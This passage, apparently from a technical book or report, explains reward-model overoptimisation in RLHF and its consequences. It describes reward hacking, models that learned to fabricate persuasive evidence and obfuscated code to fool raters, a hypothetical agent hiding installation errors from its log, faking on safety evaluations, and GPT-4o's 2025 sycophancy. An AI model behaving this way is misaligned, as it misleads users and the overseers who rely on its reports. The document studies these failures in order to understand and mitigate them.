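Measuring this effect with people is expensive because detecting a small change in quality takes many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of the raters. (This is a different Gao from the one who led Google's label-flipping experiment.) They treated the scores of a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher, so the labels contained no slips or contradictions. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

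They used two optimisation methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The policy writes *n* answers and the user gets the one with the highest proxy score. The reinforcement learning was mostly done without a KL penalty. For both methods, they measured the policy's distance from its starting point as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 6, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

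The proxy score went on rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. The researchers fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. A larger *a* means a faster initial improvement, and a larger *b* means that further optimisation erodes it sooner. The whole gain disappears at four times the KL of the peak under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep start, which the researchers accept cannot be right.

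Individual questions follow these averages only loosely. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Number of answers to choose from | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole drilled in search of fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
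| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is "a sponge", but with 100 answers to choose from, the proxy scored "a tornado" highest. The gold model was also wrong, since it scored "a pothole" above "a sponge". The experiments show only how far a proxy departs from the gold model. Any gap between the gold model and what people want is additional, and the researchers call this their main limitation.

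### Why the gold score falls

More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not. Larger proxies also did better. In the reinforcement learning fits, *a* could stay the same for every proxy size while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mainly slowed the erosion. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

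Simple random noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both following a bell curve centred on zero. An answer with proxy score *s* then has an average gold score of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score. The gain in gold score is smaller than the gain in proxy score but never becomes a loss, much as random label flips shrink a preference without reversing it.

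The fall must therefore have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or a systematic error in the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the main cause is that the proxy becomes less reliable as answers move away from those in its training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. They also warn that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

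### Later tests

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the evidence that the gold score rises and then falls is better than the evidence for the formula's logarithm. *RePO* (2025) fitted the same formula but measured optimisation by the average reward margin during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

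The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the average gain in true reward Δ can't exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards among answers, and *p* the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Once *K* passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. Doubling the number of labels therefore justifies only about 0.7 more KL.

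They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line in *M* explained 57%. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 labels would raise it by only about 40%. Log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%, but significantly worse for the larger proxies with clean labels. The pattern also held when 33.6% of the labels were randomly reversed. The experiments used no human labels, and the researchers reweighted or selected a fixed model's answers without training a policy.

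Their theory also helps explain the fall. It includes an ideal reward model that gives an average score to any answer the labels don't cover. Optimising against that model never lowers the true reward. The danger comes from reward models that give unfamiliar answers high scores without evidence.

### Why a small average error gives no bound

Written as a formula, the best policy under the penalised objective is

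$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The reward appears in an exponent, so a large error on one rare answer can outweigh correct scores on all the others.

Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 of the starting model's answers to the programmer's question deserve a reward of 0 and get it. The remaining answer wrongly advises the programmer to switch off the database's access controls. Even a generous rater would give it no more than 0, but the reward model gives it 5. The average error across the starting model's answers is 0.001 × 5, or 0.005. A developer who read 500 of those answers would have a 61% chance of not seeing the bad one.

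With β = 0.5, training multiplies the bad answer's weight by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises it from 0.001 to about 22. The other answers' combined weight stays at 0.999, so after rescaling, the policy gives the bad answer about 96% of the time. If the answer's true reward were −1 and the reward model still overrated it by 5, the policy would give it about 75% of the time.

A reward model can score ordinary answers accurately and still lead optimisation to a bad one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a three-answer example in which the reward tends to rise with true quality across the starting model's output. The worst answer has a starting probability of only 2% but the highest reward, so strong optimisation favours it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the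 problem "decision-dependent" because optimisation changes which answers the reward model has to score.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that takes this shift into account:

$$|\text{estimated value} - \text{true value}| \;\le\; C \times \text{root-mean-square error on the labelling data}$$

The value here is the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty. The coverage factor *C* measures how far the trained policy's questions and answers have moved from those in the labelling data, and is 1 if they haven't moved. It is the square root of the average squared ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, with the average taken over the old answers.

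In the example, the root-mean-square error still looks small at 0.158, but the bad answer has become 957 times as likely, so *C* is about 30. The bound is 4.78, and the reward model overstates the policy's value by that amount. A developer who knew only the error and *C* could not have proved a tighter bound.

The theorem assumes that *C* is finite and that the trained policy gives no answer that had zero probability in the labelling data. Applying it also requires the reward model's error against the true reward, which Tang and colleagues note developers typically cannot observe from preference labels. A change in the questions can also raise *C*. If 1% of the labelled questions concern security and all of a bank team's questions do, *C* is 10 before the policy has changed, even if the security questions are of the same kind.

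### When extreme errors are common enough

The worked example used a single error of 5. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors can be arbitrarily large. Its result depends on whether the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Financial returns are a familiar example.

If the rewards of the starting model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any reward target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy provably exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the starting model.

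Suppose an answer from the starting model has a 1/*t*² chance of a reward above *t*. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them once in 100 answers raises the average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.08. A policy that instead produces rewards above 100,000 once in 10,000 answers gets the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.0013. In the second case the average reward rises a lot, even though 9,999 answers in 10,000 are like those of the starting model.

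The researchers use "catastrophic" to mean no real improvement over the starting model, which need not be a disaster for users. They prove only that such policies exist, and training may never find one. Capping the reward would prevent the problem but could introduce other errors if true rewards can be very large.

If errors and true quality are instead both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough can make the best policy's true quality as high as desired. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, mostly on random text and a chatbot's answers, and found that the rewards looked mainly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an extreme reward. A policy that produced the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

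The independence assumption is harder to defend, and the researchers think real errors violate it. In one of their examples, the reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but its scores vary widely for mediocre answers and not at all for very good or very bad ones. The reward model then gives its highest scores to mediocre answers it has overrated. Selecting for ever higher scores brings true quality back to its starting average, even though no error is heavy-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

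### Stopping early and penalising more

A developer can stop training before quality falls. The proxy score keeps rising even as quality falls, so the developer needs fresh human judgments at several points in training. These are expensive if the decline is gradual, because distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 58% one by two standard errors takes about 4,800 comparisons at each point. Even if the developer stops when average quality peaks, a rare dangerous answer may have become much more common by then.

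A stronger KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. The next table shows the effect of different penalties in two cases, the bad answer above and the seven-to-three preference for parameterised queries. In the second case, the starting model gives each of two answers half the time.

| Penalty β | How often the policy gives the bad answer | How often it gives the better of the two answers |
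|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 54% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 60% |
| 1 | 13% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 84% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not produce a better gold score at any given KL, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this may depend on the training settings.

A chi-squared penalty does better than the KL penalty on this example. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, so it penalises making a rare answer common far more heavily. With a chi-squared penalty of strength 0.5, the bad answer would rise from 0.1% to only about 0.6%, and the better of the two ordinary answers would still reach 71%. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses chi-squared regularisation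 to limit over-optimisation. The strength is still a compromise, since too strong a penalty makes the policy overcautious and too weak a penalty lets over-optimisation return.

### Ensembles and fresh labels

A developer can train several reward models and use their average score, or the lowest score any of them gives. In the worked example with β = 0.5, if only one of three models overrates the bad answer, the policy gives that answer 2.7% of the time with the average score, and the rate stays at 0.1% with the lowest score. If all three models make the same error, the rate is 96% again with either method.

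Ensembles therefore help to the extent that their members make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported that ensembles reduced overoptimisation when the labels came from a gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels and found that ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a group of AI evaluators. The group's scores were smoother than a single evaluator's, but after long training the group's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

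Collecting new labels addresses the cause more directly. After each round of training, raters judge the policy's new answers, and the developer retrains the reward model. In the worked example, the bad answer now makes up 96% of the output, so raters will certainly see it. The next reward model can correct the error if raters recognise the answer as bad, but if the answer convinces them, their new labels will repeat the error. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the procedure as effective but expensive and slow.

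Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit of splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much gain. The formula assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round. It implies that the peak gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds without limit, but the researchers expected the formula to fail beyond some point.

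*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) later tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The reward models became more robust with each round, especially when they were trained on the labels from all rounds so far. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round.

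### The guarantees that remain

A limit on the reward's largest error would give a guarantee. *PoEM* (2026) states that if a reward is wrong by at most ε on every answer, the value it assigns to any policy is also wrong by at most ε. In the worked example, ε is 5, even though the average error is 0.005. To establish a useful ε, a developer would have to check every answer the policy might give, which is impossible when the policy is a language model.

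The KL divergence also limits how common a rare answer can become, whatever the reward model's errors, but the limit is loose. If the KL on a question is 1, an answer that the starting model gave once in 1,000 times can rise to 22%. Even a KL of 0.1 allows it to reach nearly 4%. To use this limit, a downstream security team would need the developer to disclose the KL on questions like its own, and would need to know how often the starting model gave the dangerous answer. Without those figures, the team has to estimate the rate by testing the trained model, and test again whenever the developer retrains it.

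## Models that learned to convince raters of wrong answers

Testing a trained model helps only if the people checking its answers can tell which are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. It compared models before and after RLHF on tasks with known correct answers.

### Two tasks with known answers

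In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already decided which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

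Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human labels to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests.

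Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the model's answers to reading questions, with three minutes for each question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged its programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
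|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were correct only slightly more often. The raters' error rate of 58.5% on a two-way choice is worse than chance, though the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, so "not sure" verdicts on correct answers counted as errors.

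The last column matters most for security because it covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each case. On the reading task, RLHF raised the share of wrong answers that raters accepted from less than half to about two-thirds. A majority vote would no longer help, since if every wrong answer fooled each rater independently at the rate in the table's first row, a majority of three would have accepted 37% of wrong answers before training and 72% after it.

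Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the case, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so the change was not due to a few gullible people. Lower effort does not explain it either, since raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### How approval selects persuasive errors

A model can learn to convince raters of wrong answers without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose a model can't work out the answer to a question, so everything it writes about that question is wrong. Before training, 80% of its answers are clumsy, and raters accept 30% of those. The other 20% are persuasive, and raters accept 80% of those, so they accept 40% of the wrong answers overall. If the reward equals the acceptance rate and the KL penalty β is 0.25, training raises the share of persuasive answers to 65%, and raters then accept 62% of the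 wrong answers. Training favoured the answers that raters accepted more often, but the model still can't produce a correct one. Training can also favour answers that flatter users, if raters approve of them.

If the gap between approval and correctness leads raters to accept more wrong answers, rewarding correctness directly should prevent most of the increase. Wen and colleagues tested this on 160 of their questions. The models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards.

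Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often cited irrelevant evidence, or began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions after RLHF, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

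The programming result follows fairly directly from a reward for passing simple tests. The reading results are better evidence about human labels, because both reward models used in the reading experiments learned from people's judgments.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe worked very well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

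### Time limits and newer models

The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most adults would need about 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The experiment therefore shows what happens when raters don't have enough time to check an answer. It doesn't show that these errors would fool a careful reader. But the time limit is not unusual. Wen and colleagues note that much of the feedback companies collect comes from untrained users who may spend about a minute on a judgment.

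Current models are far more capable than the two in the experiment. They make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but their remaining mistakes could be harder to spot. The experiment cannot show which of these changes matters more.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested newer open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters for a related behaviour called faking, in which a model seems to comply with a harmful request but gives an answer that would not work. Models trained with DPO faked slightly less often than models with only supervised training. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only six models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Faking also differs from persuading a rater that a wrong answer is right, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts Wen's.

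### Faults that raters miss with more time

Casper and colleagues cite *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI asked contractors to review short pieces of ChatGPT's code into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. Language models still caught substantially more of the bugs. The researchers think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough and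 the bugs were difficult.

One of their examples is a security flaw in code written by ChatGPT. The function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. The path to a folder called "/safedir-private" begins with them too, so a user could read files there. A rater who tested the function with one file inside "/safedir" and one in an unrelated folder would see it work correctly both times.

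The file question comes from an experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In it, 47 people worked on five programming tasks with security risks. One task, like the programmer's question, involved putting a user's text into a database. On four of the five tasks, the 33 people with an AI assistant wrote insecure code more often than the 14 without one. Those with the assistant were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

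Casper and colleagues cite this experiment to show that people miss vulnerabilities introduced by AI. The experiment is only indirect evidence about raters, because the participants were writing code, not reviewing it, and most were students. The size of the effect also seems to vary. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes a C programming experiment in which AI suggestions led to only 10% more security bugs. Perry and colleagues had mixed results on their C task.

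### Actions that raters cannot see

Sometimes raters can't see the evidence that a result is bad. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that learned from people's choices between video clips. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Even a careful rater could have preferred the wrong clip, because depth was hard to judge. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

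The same problem can arise when a rater sees only part of the record of an agent's work on a computer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical agent that has to install CUDA, software for running programs on a graphics card. The agent can add an instruction that discards any error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, and the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

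RLHF will reward the agent according to what the rater believes happened:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Here *s* is what the agent did, *o(s)* is the log the rater sees, *B* is the probability the rater gives to each possible explanation *s′* of that log, and *G* is the true value of each outcome.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, doing nothing 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success produces the same log whether or not the agent discards error messages. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure.

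| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0 | 2.7 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but RLHF would teach the agent to hide them. It would teach the agent to show them only if the rater believed that the agent had hidden a failure in at least five out of six logs that show no errors.

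If raters are instead too suspicious and assume that a silent log means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce long logs that users don't want. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification" and call hiding errors "deceptive inflation". They prove that when each outcome always produces the same log, a policy that is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who follows a Bradley-Terry model. The problem also applies to DPO.

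Training can account for raters' limited view. In four small simulations with an artificial rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for what the rater could see found it in three. But that version required exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs, which no developer has. Even this knowledge may not be enough in the CUDA example, because a success looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Developers therefore cannot learn from any number of comparisons whether the rater would value the two differently.

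A downstream security team has an advantage over these raters if it can record the agent's commands and error messages where the agent cannot change them.

### What raters believe about the agent

Two raters who see the same behaviour may label it differently because they expect different things of the agent. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of videos from a driving simulator. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

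People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The result needs repeating because the analysis used only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident in.

Raters' expectations of an agent matter because a shortcut that is safe for a flawless agent may be dangerous for one that makes mistakes. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with a cliff at one edge. When half of the agent's moves were random, training it on labels based on perfect control led it to walk too close to the cliff. It scored −8.45 on average, compared with −7.36 when the labels were based on its real abilities. But when only a tenth of its moves were random, the agent did better with labels based on perfect control than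 with labels based on its real abilities.

Raters who overestimate a coding agent might prefer that it change a live database without asking for approval. If a company showed all its raters the same impressive demonstration, they would probably all overestimate the agent. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them its current behaviour.

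### AI-assisted review

The main response to these problems is to give raters an AI critic that points out possible faults but leaves the verdict to them. This approach relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. A rater who would never have thought of "/safedir-private" can check the objection in a minute once the critic raises it. Some developers go further and replace the raters with AI judges.

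In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model gave them critiques. They also found 50% more of the flaws that writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. However, the models seemed to detect some flaws that they could not explain to a person.

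McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF, which could have recreated the original problem by rewarding criticism that merely sounded convincing. To reduce that risk, they had contractors insert bugs into code, describe the bugs, and then rank critiques of the code. The contractors knew where the bugs were, so they could check whether a critique mentioned them.

On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human critiques 63% of the time. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than those who worked alone.

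The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Reviewers who worked with it filtered out some of these errors but still made more of them than reviewers without it. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance between the two would produce the best training data.

They also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only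 answers the critic had already flagged. About three in four of the critic's reports led to no substantial change in the rating, either because the fault was minor or because it did not exist.

This experiment didn't include training a chatbot on the improved labels, so it doesn't show how much safer that would make the chatbot. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but add consistent ones of their own. Reviewers who use the same critic might all miss the flaws it misses, instead of making separate mistakes. A security team can check for this by planting known flaws in code and comparing how many its reviewers catch with the critic and without it.

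## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it started withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

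Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means endorsing a claim, a plan or a piece of work that a good adviser would correct. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. If the programmer has already built the home-made filter and asks, "My filter strips out quotation marks, so I'm safe from injection attacks, right?", the sycophantic answer is yes.

### The new reward signal

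In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post of 29 April, OpenAI blamed the episode on too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it described the training in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them.

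The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 and flattery 0, and user ratings score them the other way around. With 60% of the weight on the main signal and 40% on user ratings, the correction scores 0.6 and the flattery 0.4. If the KL penalty β is 0.1 and the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained policy corrects the user 88% of the time. If the main signal's weight falls to 45%, the policy corrects the user only 27% of the time.

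OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the actual weights or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault came from the ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

### Why the release checks missed it

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
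|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked the update |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and high-stakes questions | No test for sycophancy |

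The update, which staff called HH, had competed with several other versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that trial users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. But OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Either way, OpenAI knew of the testers' doubts and released the update because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

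The user trial was a poor check on training that had rewarded user approval, because it measured thumbs ratings again, along with preferences and usage, which flattery could also raise. A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much users liked the answers, but it would not have shown whether the answers deserved to be liked. OpenAI also chose HH over the other candidates partly on those results, which selected further for approval, much as best-of-n sampling selects for a high score from a reward model.

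A good trial result could even raise the probability that an update is sycophantic. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of candidate updates are markedly sycophantic, and that 90% of those do well with users, compared with 60% of the others. About 14% of the candidates that do well are then sycophantic. If expert testers object to 70% of the sycophantic candidates in this group and 10% of the others, a candidate they object to has a 54% chance of being sycophantic. Objections from a few experts can therefore be better evidence than approval from thousands of users.

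The offline tests run before release did not depend on user ratings in the same way. They failed because none of them measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

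OpenAI then changed its release process. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch even when user trials look good. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned early trials for volunteers in some cases. It had said little about this update because it expected few people to notice, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations. Downstream security teams need these notices to know when to repeat their tests.

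### Agreement as a shared error

If ChatGPT users on opposite sides of a question reward answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to favor agreement itself. Their biases then don't cancel out, because even users who are wrong about different things give ratings that push training in the same direction.

Researchers had found signs of this bias well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used those features to predict which answer the human chose. The statistical model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive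 features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe, because the researchers had picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts and the workers could not look anything up.

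Those workers were judging answers to somebody else's misconception, but a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up may be judging an answer to their own. The programmer who built the filter, for example, has a reason to like an answer that approves of the filter. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that labels from the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters, but they did not test this.

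### When training amplifies agreement

Their main result gives the condition under which RLHF makes sycophancy worse. Take a question that contains a false belief, and divide the starting model's possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. In the notation used for the KL penalty earlier, the best policy endorses the belief more often than the starting model did exactly when

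$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{endorses}\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]$$

When the penalty is strong, this roughly means that endorsing answers earn a higher reward on average. Suppose the starting model endorses the programmer's filter 20% of the time, and every endorsing answer scores 0.5 above every correcting one. Training raises the share to 40% with β = 0.5 and to 65% with β = 0.25. If the starting model endorsed the filter only 1% of the time, training with β = 0.5 would raise the share to 2.7%, so a starting model that reliably corrects the mistake is partly protected.

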